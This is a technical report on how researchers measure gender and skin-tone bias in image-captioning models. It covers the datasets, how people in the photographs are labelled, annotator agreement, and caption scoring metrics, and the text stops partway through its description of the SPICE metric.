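# Gender and demographic bias in image captioning: measuring differences between groups and explaining why datasets disagree

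## What captioning models do and how they can treat groups differently

Image captioning software automatically writes a sentence that describes a picture. Search engines use it to index photographs, and phone apps use it to tell blind people what is in front of the camera. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been checking whether it describes people less accurately, or just differently, depending on the gender, age, skin tone or ethnicity that a viewer would assign to them. The gaps they find are often small, their size depends on how the researchers score a caption, and a model that does better on men in one collection of photographs may do better on women in another. These results disagree partly because of how models produce captions.

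### From image to sentence

The basic design is more than a decade old. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, joined two neural networks. The first, the image encoder, turns the pixels into a list of numbers that summarises the picture. It had already learned to sort photographs into object categories, so the summary is rich in information about objects. The second, the text generator, starts from that summary and builds the caption one word at a time. At every step it gives each word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the image and on the words so far. The program picks a word, adds it to the sentence and repeats until it picks a marker for the end. For an image $I$ and a caption $S$ with the words $S_1, \dots, S_N$, the probability of the whole caption is a product:

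$$p(S \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(S_t \mid I, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Captioning models are trained on photographs that already have captions. One source was COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of Flickr photographs with five captions per photograph, written by crowd workers. Vinyals and colleagues used 82,783 of its images for training. For each pair of image and caption, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human caption slightly more probable. A word lowers the training loss if people tend to write it about pictures of that sort, whether or not it is true of the particular picture.

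Captioners of this kind, from roughly 2015 to 2021, only wrote captions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the early systems as bespoke, with each one built for a single task and trained on a fairly small dataset. Today's general vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, keep the image encoder but use a large language model to do the writing, with a connector between the two. They are trained on millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web and then through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. According to *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), most current VLMs update the encoder and the language model together during training. The paper's own experiment trained only a connector of 50 million parameters and left the language model of 743 billion parameters unchanged.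 In a model trained this way, the language model's tendencies come from text alone.

The move from older captioners to vision-language models (VLMs) makes bias harder to measure. Older captioners wrote a short sentence in the style of their training captions, whatever the user wanted. A VLM writes a line or a page depending on the prompt, so any measurement of its bias has to account for the prompt. Its training data are also harder to inspect. Anyone can count how often "man" and "snowboard" occur together in COCO's captions, but hardly anyone outside the developer can do the same for a commercial VLM's training data.

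Those counts matter most when the picture is unclear. Take an invented case: a photograph of a ski slope with a distant figure on a snowboard, in a helmet, goggles and a thick jacket. Suppose that among 100 training photographs like it, the human caption has "man" in 70, "woman" in 10 and "person" in 20. The encoder's summary covers the slope, the board and a small upright shape, and the shape fits all three words equally well. The generator then does best in training by copying the proportions, with a probability of 0.7 for "man", 0.1 for "woman" and 0.2 for "person". So far it has only reproduced its data. But captioning programs usually take the most probable word or sentence instead of drawing at random, so "man" wins every time, and 70% in the training captions becomes 100% in the output. The mistakes all fall on one side, too. Every distant woman on a snowboard turns into a man, and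 no man turns into a woman. (Hendricks and colleagues studied this kind of failure in 2018, in *Women also Snowboard*.)

Captioning models can assign a gender to a person even when the picture leaves it unclear. *BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on COCO photographs in which human annotators were unsure of the person's gender, for instance because something hid the person or the camera was behind them. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, used a gendered word in 36% of its captions for these photographs, and LLaVA-NeXT, from early 2024, did so in 16%. These percentages don't show whether the models guessed male or female more often, or whether the scene, the clothes or some cue that the annotators missed prompted the guesses.

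### Three questions under one word

It is common to call all of this "bias", and the word covers too much. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, make that complaint about most of the research before theirs. At least three questions need separate answers:

1. Is the caption worse for one group? Researchers usually score a model's captions against reference captions, which are descriptions of the same images by people, and average the scores by group. The difference between two groups' averages is the quality gap.
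2. Does the caption give the person the wrong gender? The share of captions that do is the gender error rate. It needs a companion figure, the reveal rate, which is the share of captions with any word for the person's gender at all.
3. Do captions of similar scenes differ in substance from one group to the other, leaving aside the words that name the group? If they do so systematically, there is a content difference.

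In an invented example, a photograph has the reference caption "A woman in a white jacket slices fish at a restaurant counter." For a near-identical photograph of a man, the model under test wrote "A chef slices fish at a restaurant counter." Here are three captions it might write for the woman.

| Candidate caption | Quality | Gender | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A man in a white jacket slices fish at a restaurant counter." | High: 11 of 12 words match the reference | Wrong | Same activity and place as in the man's caption |
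| "A person standing in a room." | Poor | No gender word | Activity and place missing |
| "A smiling woman makes dinner in a kitchen." | Middling | Right | Home cooking, where the man's caption has a chef at work |

The top caption would score well on any metric that counts matching words, but its one mistake may be the one the woman in the picture would mind most. The middle caption is nearly useless, yet some researchers would count it as correct on gender because it contains no wrong gender word. The bottom caption also passes the gender test, and its slant is visible only in comparison with the man's caption. A single caption can't answer any of the three questions about groups, because any model makes odd mistakes about anybody and a difference between groups appears only across many images.

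Measurements on current models support assessing caption quality and group differences separately. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, put a few captioned example images in the prompts of six open VLMs before asking for a new caption. When all the examples showed men, errors tended to shift towards the women in the test images, and the reverse happened with examples of women. The team counted a gender-neutral caption as correct and a caption with both genders as an error. The effect on captions was modest, and examples of women moved the error gap in the expected direction for all six models on one caption dataset but for only four on COCO images. Standard quality scores stayed stable throughout, so they would not have revealed the shift.

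### Who is affected, and how

Captions matter both to the people who read them and to the people in the pictures. Among readers, blind and low-vision people depend on captions most, because they often have no other way to check the image. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people spend two weeks using a description app that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its descriptions scored an average of 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 in the team's earlier study of an app with an older captioning model. Its answers to follow-up questions were much worse, with 22% of them wrong, yet participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Those errors include mistakes of every kind, many of them in reading text, but nothing in a sentence would reveal a wrong gender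 any more than a wrong dosage on a pill bottle.

*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports interviews with users of the app Be My AI. They liked being told people's gender, age and ethnicity, details that sighted people take in at a glance, but three said the app had gotten someone's gender wrong. In one case, a hidden ponytail made the person's hair look short, and in another, the person was a woman with short hair. These reports show that the error happens in daily use, but they don't show how often.

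Some people who rely on image descriptions are also at risk of being misdescribed. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were also Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said that misrepresentation, by people as well as by software, had hurt them badly. One of them, who was neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI on photographs of themselves, and it sometimes described them as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Most participants wanted more information about other people's appearance than they were getting. If the writer of a description could not ask the person how they identify, 24 of the 25 preferred visible details such as skin tone to identity labels. Six thought companies should release AI descriptions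 of race, gender and disability, nine wanted them to wait until developers had dealt with the risks, and ten were sceptical of the whole idea.

Companies have tried to avoid gender errors by leaving gendered words out. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook built its automatic alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers speak aloud. Facebook started with 200 common concepts and removed 103, including every word for gender. In 2020 Google likewise replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image-labelling service, on the grounds that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". Such a rule reduces the gender error rate to zero if neutral captions count as correct. It does little about differences in the rest of the caption, and Facebook's list still included "beard" and "jewelry". Blind users also got less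 information than they had asked for.

For the people in the picture, Wang and colleagues sort the damage into five types of representational harm, meaning harm that comes from casting some social groups in a less favourable light than others:

- Denying people the opportunity to self-identify: somebody else imposes an identity category on a person. The word "woman" under a stranger's photograph does this even when the guess is right.
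- Reifying social groups: a caption treats the link between a visible trait and a group as a fact of nature, as if short hair made someone a man.
- Stereotyping: oversimplified beliefs about a group prop up a harmful social hierarchy. The home kitchen in the invented example is a mild case.
- Erasing: people, attributes or objects that belong to a group go unrecognised, as when a turban becomes a "hat".
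- Demeaning: a caption casts a group as lower in status, for instance by calling grown women "girls".

The list of five harms comes from earlier work on image tagging, the assignment of single labels to a picture. The later version of that work, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), has four types. A developer cannot reduce all five harms at once. For example, a neutral caption avoids imposing a gender, but a few of the transgender and non-binary people whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted their gender stated correctly, as a form of affirmation.

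Wang and colleagues explain that captioning can cause these harms in more ways than tagging can. A caption covers only what is most salient, so it might mention a football when a man is holding it but not when a woman is. A caption also ties adjectives and verbs to particular people, and it draws on an open vocabulary that nobody can vet in advance. The harm may come from the encoder, the text generator or the human captions they learned from. In COCO, Wang and colleagues found one of four known demeaning patterns in 178 human captions and in 27 captions by VinVL, a leading captioner of 2021. The rates may hardly differ, because COCO has five human captions for each image and VinVL generated only one.

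### Perceived attributes

To compare groups, researchers need to know who belongs to each, but most people in photographs on the web were never asked. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) point out that most fairness research in computer vision reuses images that lack consent or self-reported demographics, so researchers guess race and gender from appearance. These guesses are perceived attributes, meaning the gender, age, skin tone or ethnicity that an observer assigns to a pictured person.

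*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) paid crowd workers to label people in COCO photographs and acknowledges the weaknesses of such labels. A label may differ from the person's identity, and it depends on the annotators' own ideas about what a man or a woman looks like. It also reduces people to a few categories, in this case two genders and a six-point scale of skin colour as a stand-in for race. Annotators disagreed most about children, people with obscured faces and people whose looks go against gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Be My AI also made mistakes over short hair. Since researchers often drop images without a clear label, a benchmark may leave out some of the people whom a model is most likely to misgender.

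A captioning model receives only the image, so perceived gender is the right attribute to vary when testing whether a person's appearance changes the caption. Judging whether the caption describes the person correctly requires that person's own account. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues built the dataset FHIBE with 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who agreed to the use of their photographs and reported their own pronouns and ancestry. The researchers tested general models on it by asking questions about the images, but did not score captions.

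### The steps of a measurement

Zhao and colleagues labelled the people, compared caption scores, looked at how the photographs themselves differed, and then compared the wording again with those differences taken into account. A full measurement adds a little to that order:

1. Choose the images and label the perceived attributes of the people in them.
2. Generate a caption for every image with the same model version, prompt and settings.
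3. Score the captions for quality, for gender words and for content, and keep the three results apart.
4. Find out how the two groups' photographs differ in scene features (objects, background, colours and framing), and compare the captions again with those features as equal as possible. In COCO, Zhao and colleagues found lighter-skinned people more often among furniture and darker-skinned people more often outdoors and near vehicles.
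5. Test whether the gap that remains is larger than chance alone would produce.
6. Repeat the measurement on a second dataset. If the gap shrinks or changes direction, go back through the earlier steps to find out why.

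## Choosing images and labelling the people in them

Computing a quality gap requires photographs of people, labels for their perceived attributes, and a reference caption for every photograph. Few public collections have all three. The best-known image sets for measuring gender bias are COCO-gender, PHASE, FACET and MIAP, and a fifth set, FairFace, has labelled faces. Of the five, only COCO-gender and PHASE include captions.

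### Five image sets

COCO-gender, the set that Zhao and colleagues labelled, covers 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO images, and every image has COCO's five reference captions.

PHASE, introduced in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), covers more attributes. It has 18,889 images from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images. Crowd workers labelled 35,347 people in them for age, gender, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity. The only caption for each image is its alt text from the web, in which names were replaced with general terms, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". A model that plainly describes what is in the picture can score badly when its caption is compared with this text.

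Technology companies built FACET and MIAP to test programs that classify images or find people in them. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) labelled 49,551 people in 31,702 images from Segment Anything 1 Billion, a large photo collection. Their 13 attributes include gender presentation, age group, skin tone and hair type. They used captions to pick the images, but the files they released contain only boxes, outlines and labels. For Google's MIAP, described in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) had annotators mark 454,331 people in 100,000 pictures from the Open Images collection and label their gender presentation and age, but not skin tone. Open Images has spoken and written descriptions of some of its pictures, so researchers might find reference captions there with some searching.

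Most public face collections were overwhelmingly white, so Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, gathered 108,501 faces and balanced them across seven race groups. But *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged the dataset's nine age bands into five and found uneven numbers of faces across combinations of race and age. The images are crops of 224 by 224 pixels, so a captioning model has little to describe except a face.

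| Set | Images and people | Perceived attributes | Who labelled | Group balance | Reference captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 15,762 images, 28,315 people | Gender, skin tone (6 types) | Three crowd workers per person | 2.0 men per woman; 7.5 lighter-skinned people per darker-skinned person | Five per image |
| PHASE | 18,889 images, 35,347 people | Gender, age, skin tone (6 types), ethnicity | Three crowd workers per person | 1.8 men per woman; 5.1 lighter-skinned people per darker-skinned person | One per image (web alt text) |
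| FACET | 31,702 images, 49,551 people | Gender presentation, age, skin tone (10 tones), hair and others | Trained annotators in several countries, three per person for skin tone | About 3.3 men per woman; mostly middling skin tones | None |
| MIAP | 100,000 images, 454,331 people | Gender presentation, age | Human annotators with written guidelines | 1.7 men per woman | None in the set |
| FairFace | 108,501 faces | Gender, age, race | Three crowd workers per face, then a check with a model's help | Seven race groups of similar size | None |

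The usual quality scores require reference captions. A reveal rate needs only the model's caption, and a gender error rate needs the caption and a gender label, so FACET and MIAP can support both. They can also support a comparison of the content of captions for two groups, but not a check of whether human captions differ in the same way.

By the ratios in the table, COCO-gender is less balanced than PHASE on both gender and skin tone. Garcia and colleagues conclude that their web images (PHASE) are more unbalanced than COCO, but they subtract percentages instead of dividing them. Men outnumber women by 28.5 percentage points in PHASE and by 23.7 in COCO-gender. Workers were unsure about the gender of 26.6% of the people in COCO-gender, against less than 1% in PHASE, which lowers COCO-gender's percentages of both men and women and so narrows the gap between them.

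### How a photograph gets in

MIAP was created because the earlier labels in Open Images missed people. An image classifier generated labels for each picture, human annotators confirmed or rejected them, and other annotators drew boxes for the most specific confirmed labels. If the classifier generated "woman" but not "man" for a group in business suits, only the woman got a box. In one wedding photograph only the bride had a box, and in a military photograph the woman in uniform had none. When Google's annotators boxed everybody, 30% of the images gained at least one person. The number of people with a feminine label rose by 32% and the number with a masculine label by 21%, so the old boxes had missed women, or left their gender unspecified, more often than they had for men.

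PHASE also used software, in this case an object detector, to find people. The team kept those who covered more than 5,000 pixels and checked each one by hand. On COCO images, the same detector found 55% of lighter-skinned people and 49% of darker-skinned people. Garcia and colleagues judged this difference too small to explain the imbalance in PHASE, and a calculation supports their judgment. If the detector found the same percentage of each group in PHASE's images, correcting for the people it missed would raise the darker-skinned share of people with a clear label from 16.5% to about 18%.

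To select images for FACET, Gustafson and colleagues chose 52 types of person, such as nurse, guitarist and backpacker, and searched captions and tags for related terms. Annotators then rejected about 80% of the candidates. Because the search relied on text, the sample depends on how people wrote the captions. A woman with a guitar whose caption says only "a woman on stage" was less likely to be included than a man whose caption calls him a guitarist. Annotators drew boxes only around people who fit one of the 52 types. A passer-by behind the guitarist has no label, so an image with one labelled person may still show several people.

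For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo began with a random sample of Flickr faces and estimated the racial make-up of each country's photographs. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped taking photographs from the United States and Europe. Race in the dataset is therefore probably correlated with country, and with anything about the photographs that varies between countries.

### From people to image labels in COCO-gender

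Zhao and colleagues started with the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set. They kept only people whose bounding box, the rectangle drawn around a person, covered at least 5,500 pixels (roughly 74 by 74), because they did not expect anyone to judge gender or skin colour reliably in smaller boxes. The invented snowboarder from the previous section would probably be too small to include.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at each photograph with a blue box around the person to be labelled. They chose male, female or unsure, and then one of six skin types or unsure. Every batch of 50 images contained five with known answers, and the team accepted only workers who got those right. A label was assigned when at least two of the three workers agreed. Of the people in the boxes, 47.4% were labelled male, 23.7% female and 26.6% unsure,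 and there was no consensus on the other 2.2%.

The skin types come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Types 5 and 6 made up only 3.6% of the people, too few for most comparisons, so the team merged types 1 to 3 into "lighter" and 4 to 6 into "darker". After merging, 61.0% of the people were labelled lighter and 8.1% darker. Most of the rest were labelled unsure or had no consensus label.

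A caption describes a whole image, so the labels for people had to be combined into one label per image. Each image gets the label of its largest person, on the assumption that captions mostly describe that person. But if the second-largest person is of the opposite gender and has a box more than half the size of the largest person's, the image is labelled "both". For example, if a woman's box covers 30,000 pixels and the box of a man behind her covers 14,000, the image is labelled female. If his box covers 16,000, it is labelled "both". The rule goes wrong when the caption is about someone other than the largest person. If it describes a man on a horse who appears much smaller than a woman in the crowd in front of him, the caption's score counts towards the women's average.

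Other teams use stricter rules. For image-level comparisons in PHASE, everyone labelled in the picture must have the same label. Xiang and colleagues keep only images with a single person. The choice affects which photographs are left:

| Photograph | Largest person decides | Everyone must match | One person only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman alone | Woman | Woman | Woman |
| A woman with a much smaller man behind her | Woman | Left out | Left out |
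| A woman and a man of equal size | "Both" | Left out | Left out |
| A men's football team | Man | Man | Left out |

Under the largest-person rule, 47.4% of COCO-gender images are labelled male and 21.0% female. By skin tone, 64.6% are labelled lighter and 7.0% (1,096 images) darker. The two imbalances compound, because women make up a smaller share of the images labelled darker (20.6%) than of those labelled lighter (25.7%). Only 226 images (1.4%) show darker-skinned women, and lighter-skinned men appear about 23 times as often. COCO-gender has enough images to compare men with women, but so few of darker-skinned women that a few odd captions could noticeably change the average for that group.

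### Labels from captions or from people

Reading gender off the reference captions takes less work. A different team did this for COCO in 2017, labelling an image "man" or "woman" if any of its five captions contained that word and excluding images whose captions contained both. Zhao and colleagues compared these labels with their own human labels for the 5,413 resulting images. The two agreed on 66.3% and contradicted each other on 1.4%. For the remaining 32.3%, the human labels gave no single reliable gender, for instance because the person was too small or because men and women appeared together.

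Where both methods gave a label for a person's gender, the labels matched in about 98% of cases. The methods differ much more in which images they include in the sample. The workers' labels covered 10,780 images, and the caption rule correctly labelled only 3,591 of them. It missed the other two thirds and added about 1,700 images for which the workers' labels did not establish a single gender. Longer word lists, a minimum box size and stricter vote counts improved the caption rule, but every version was still inaccurate, incomplete or both.

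The labelling method affects scores as well as counts. Every image in a caption-labelled sample has at least one reference caption with a gender word, because images without one are excluded. A model that writes "man" or "woman" therefore has a word it can match, while a model that writes "person" misses a possible match. In a sample with human labels, some images have only neutral references, and on those the model that writes "person" can have the advantage. If caption writers use gender words more often for one gender, for example by calling men "man" but women "skier" or "player", the caption rule also excludes more images of the other gender.

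Researchers still use caption-derived labels when no other labels exist. Xiang and colleagues took the gender labels for one of their datasets, Densely Captioned Images, from its long human captions. Its test set has 119 images per gender, so one caption can move a group's error rate by 0.84 percentage points. Their COCO test set, which has human labels, contains 1,065 images per gender.

Captions rarely mention skin tone, so they can't be relied on to label it. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) discuss the alternatives in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. Software can label millions of images, but it usually has to find a face first, so a group whose faces it detects less often gets fewer labels. People can describe themselves, but collecting such data is expensive and tends to produce tidy, posed photographs. Outside observers can also label the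 images, but they don't always agree on a person's skin tone.

### How far annotators agree

In PHASE, three workers judged each person, and all three agreed on binary skin tone for 80% of people. That sounds high. But most people in the set look lighter-skinned to most workers, so workers who answered at random in the same proportions would also agree much of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

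$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of workers who gave the same answer, averaged over all the people labelled. $\bar P_e$ is the share that would match if every worker drew answers at random according to how common each answer is overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The gender labels in PHASE illustrate the calculation. About 63% of all answers were "man", 35% "woman" and 2% "unsure", so two answers picked at random would match with probability $0.63^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 0.52$. All three workers agreed on 92.5% of people, and exactly two agreed on another 7.1%. When only two agree, one of the three possible pairs of answers matches, so $\bar P = 0.925 + 0.071/3 \approx 0.95$. The formula then gives $(0.95 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52)$, or about 0.89, the figure Garcia and colleagues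 report.

| Attribute in PHASE | Classes, without "unsure" | All three workers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 2 | 80.0% | 0.59 |
| Age | 5 | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 6 | 27.1% | 0.24 |

Low agreement usually makes a measured gap too small. Take 1,000 invented photographs, 900 of lighter-skinned and 100 of darker-skinned people, with captions that score 3 points higher on average for the lighter group. Now let 5% of the labels in each group be wrong. That moves 45 lighter-skinned people into the darker group and 5 darker-skinned people into the lighter one. The "darker" group now has 140 members, of whom 32% don't belong there. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of wrong members in the two labelled groups, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the captions, then

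$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true gap}$$

With $a = 0.006$ and $b = 0.32$, the 3-point gap shrinks to about 2 points. Nearly all of the shrinkage comes from the small group, where 45 mislabelled people make up a far larger share than they would among 900. A small measured gap on skin tone may therefore be due to labelling errors as much as to fair captions.

Labelling mistakes are worse when they are related to the captions. Dim light makes skin look darker in a photograph, and it may also make the scene harder to describe. If workers label badly lit people as darker more often, the "darker" group will contain more of the difficult photographs, and a gap between the groups can appear even if skin tone has no effect on the captions. COCO-gender's workers also saw the person's surroundings, so the scene may have influenced some labels. To guard against this, PHASE showed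 its workers only a crop of the person when they judged age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity.

When annotators disagree, majority voting can also shrink some groups by three quarters or more while leaving others nearly whole. PHASE's workers chose "Middle Eastern" 5,513 times, enough to label about 1,840 people if all three annotators had always agreed, but only 373 people ended up with that label. The same calculation for "Southeast Asian" gives about 900 people, of whom 211 got the label, while for "Black" it gives 3,771, of whom 3,664 did. The people who get a label despite the disagreement are probably those who look most like the annotators' idea of the group. Only 16 of PHASE's validation images are labelled "Middle Eastern" when everyone in the picture must have the same label.

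High agreement doesn't prove that a label is right. Almost three quarters of PHASE's workers were from the United States, and Garcia and colleagues suspect that similar backgrounds raised the agreement on ethnicity. Zhao and colleagues checked whether workers of different races disagreed more than workers of the same race, found no substantial difference, and concluded that another mix of workers would have produced similar labels. They did not compare workers from different countries, but Schumann and colleagues did in the 2023 skin-tone study. Five photographers in India and five in the United States differed significantly on only three images, which is weak evidence of a difference between countries, but a larger experiment with crowd workers in five regions also found systematic differences. The team recommends using annotators from varied backgrounds and more annotators per image than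 usual.

### Skin tone, race and the choice of scale

Labelling skin tone requires choosing a scale. Dermatologists developed the Fitzpatrick scale to predict how easily skin burns. It originally had four types, and critics say that it still favours light skin even though the two darkest types were added later. FACET instead uses the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten tones and was designed for a broader range of people. Three annotators each pick at least two neighbouring tones for a person, and the released label records how often they chose each tone, which preserves their disagreement. Skin tone is marked unknown for 37% of the people in FACET.

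Researchers also disagree about whether to label race at all. COCO-gender uses skin colour as a proxy for race. Kärkkäinen and Joo reject that proxy because skin colour in photographs depends on the light, varies widely within each group, and did not distinguish East Asian faces from white ones in their measurements. Gustafson and colleagues leave race out, arguing that it isn't visually salient and that wrong labels can cause distress, and they also warn against treating skin tone as a proxy for it. PHASE labels both skin tone and ethnicity, using the seven groups from FairFace and an "other" class for ethnicity. A result for "darker" people in COCO-gender doesn't necessarily apply to "Black" people in PHASE, because the darker group can include people whom other annotators would call Indian or Latino.

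### Reference captions as a source of bias

Scoring treats a reference caption as the correct answer, although a person wrote it and chose what to mention. Zhao and colleagues searched COCO's training captions for a short list of racial terms and checked ambiguous words such as "white" and "black" by hand. Caption writers used a racial term for 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of people who appeared Black, 18 times as often. More than a quarter of the captions that described someone as white also mentioned a person of another race. Caption writers seem to have treated white as the default and mentioned it mainly to contrast one person with another.

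These percentages are estimates because the training images have no skin-tone labels, so the team assumed the same mix of people as in the validation set. The list also lacked nationalities, and "Japanese" alone occurs 69 times in the training captions.

The habit can change a score even when the model treats everyone alike. Suppose a model writes "A man rides a horse" for two photographs, and the references are "A man rides a horse" and "A Black man rides a horse". All four pairs of neighbouring words in the model's caption match the first reference. Only three match the second, which doesn't contain "a man", so the caption for the Black man scores lower.

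The effect on the group's average score must be small, though. Even if each such reference lowered the model's score by a quarter, a rate of 0.54% would reduce the average by little more than 0.1%. COCO's four other references usually reduce the loss further. The effect also doesn't always go in the same direction. In a test where a program had to pick the right caption for an image, it ranked the correct one first slightly more often for darker-skinned people. Garcia and colleagues suggest that racial terms may have made those captions easier to tell apart.

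Racial terms are easy to search for, but gender words probably affect scores more because they are far more common. Some caption writers put "man" or "woman" on people whom three later workers could not classify, and a model that writes "person" for such an image gets no credit for avoiding a guess. The references also contain profanity and some slurs, which any metric that counts matching words would reward a model for repeating. Zhao and colleagues counted 1,691 instances of profane language in COCO's training captions, in 0.40% of sentences.

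### Whom the filters leave out

Each step from a collection of photographs to a clean comparison removes people, and seldom at random.

COCO-gender and PHASE use binary gender labels. FACET's annotators could also choose attributes outside the gender binary, but did so for only 95 of 49,551 people, too few for a useful comparison. MIAP has no non-binary class because its creators hold that nobody can see a non-binary identity in a photograph. Researchers therefore cannot use any of these datasets to learn how captions treat non-binary people.

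The "unsure" category covers about a quarter of the people in COCO-gender and 40% in MIAP, but only 11% in FACET. Dropping these people makes the groups cleaner but probably understates the gender error rate, because it removes many of the hardest cases. A useful compromise is to compare groups on the clear cases and report separately how often the model used a gender word for the unclear ones. In MIAP's public release, everyone labelled "young" also has unknown gender, as a precaution, so a comparison of men and women excludes children.

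Single-person filters solve the problem of whom the caption describes, at a high price. *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* counts what is left when images with multiple people are gone:

| Set | Women | Men | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 1,568 | 3,156 | 2.0 |
| PHASE | 4,031 | 6,831 | 1.7 |
| FACET | 7,009 | 21,776 | 3.1 |
| MIAP | 1,459 | 4,501 | 3.1 |

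The single-person filter shrinks MIAP from 100,000 images to fewer than 6,000 and raises its ratio of men to women from 1.7 to 3.1. It also removes couples, families, teams and crowds from all four sets, so they can't be used to measure differences in whom a caption mentions first or leaves out. The filter's rule can also vary between studies. The supplement keeps 28,785 images from FACET, but Gustafson and colleagues count only about 21,000 with a single labelled person, so the supplement's rule must have been looser.

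Some teams then discard images of men until the groups are equal in size, as Xiang and colleagues did for their COCO test set. Equal numbers stop the larger group from dominating an overall average, but they don't make the photographs comparable. For example, a sample of 1,065 men on sports fields and 1,065 women in kitchens would be balanced by gender, but the settings would still differ.

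## Comparing caption quality between groups

Calculating a quality gap between groups is simple once the photographs have labels, but scoring the captions is hard because no formula directly measures whether a caption is good. The usual metrics measure how closely a caption resembles either captions that people wrote or the photograph as encoded by another model. A gap can appear on one kind of metric but not on another.

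### Four metrics

BLEU is the oldest of the common metrics. Papineni and colleagues designed it for machine translation in 2002. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ neighbouring words. For each length from one word to four, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference caption. Repeating a phrase earns no extra credit unless a reference repeats it too. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty for captions that are too short:

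$$\text{BLEU-4} = \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $c$ is the number of words in the caption and $r$ the number in the reference closest to it in length.

This example uses an invented photograph with a single reference caption, "A woman is riding a bike down the street", and three captions that a model might write for it.

| Caption | Accurate? | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU-4 |
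|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man is riding a bike down the street" | Wrong gender | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.75 |
| "A woman is riding a bike along the street" | Yes | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 0.66 |
| "A woman pedals her bicycle along the road" | Yes | 3 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

The caption with the wrong gender scores highest. Its mistake is the second word, so it breaks only two of the three-word runs and two of the four-word runs, while "along" is further inside the sentence and breaks three of each. English captions tend to name the person first, so a wrong gender lowers BLEU less than most other one-word changes do. The last caption is good English and correct in every detail, but it scores zero because it shares no three-word run with the reference.

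This is less of a problem in practice because COCO has five references per image, and one of them may well contain "bicycle" or "road". Researchers also add up the matches over all the captions in a group before dividing, so one caption without a match doesn't reduce the group's score to zero. Long captions therefore count for more than short ones, and a group's BLEU is not the average of its captions' scores.

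CIDEr, which Vedantam and colleagues introduced in 2015 specifically for image captions, also compares n-grams but gives them different weights. An n-gram's weight is its frequency in the caption times $\log(N/d)$, where $N$ is the number of images in the collection and $d$ the number of images whose references contain that n-gram. The weights for n-grams of length $n$ form a vector $g^n$. CIDEr is the cosine similarity between the caption's vector and each reference's vector, averaged over the $m$ references and the four lengths:

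$$\text{CIDEr}(c, R) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(r_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(r_j)\rVert}$$

Most papers use a variant of CIDEr that penalises differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. They then multiply by 100 for readability, so a published CIDEr of 120 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.12.

The weights affect comparisons between men and women. If references mention "man" for 30% of the images in a collection, "woman" for 15% and "toothbrush" for 0.5%, the weights are 1.2, 1.9 and 5.3, using natural logarithms. Getting the toothbrush wrong therefore lowers the score far more than getting the gender wrong. The word "woman" also counts for more than "man", whether the model uses it rightly or wrongly, because the collection shows fewer women. But the gender word is only one of about ten in a caption, so the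 effect on a group average is probably small.

SPICE, from Anderson and colleagues (2016), compares facts instead of phrases. A parser turns the caption and the references into lists of objects, attributes and relations. If $P$ is the share of the caption's facts that are in the references and $R$ the share of the references' facts that are in the caption, then

$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

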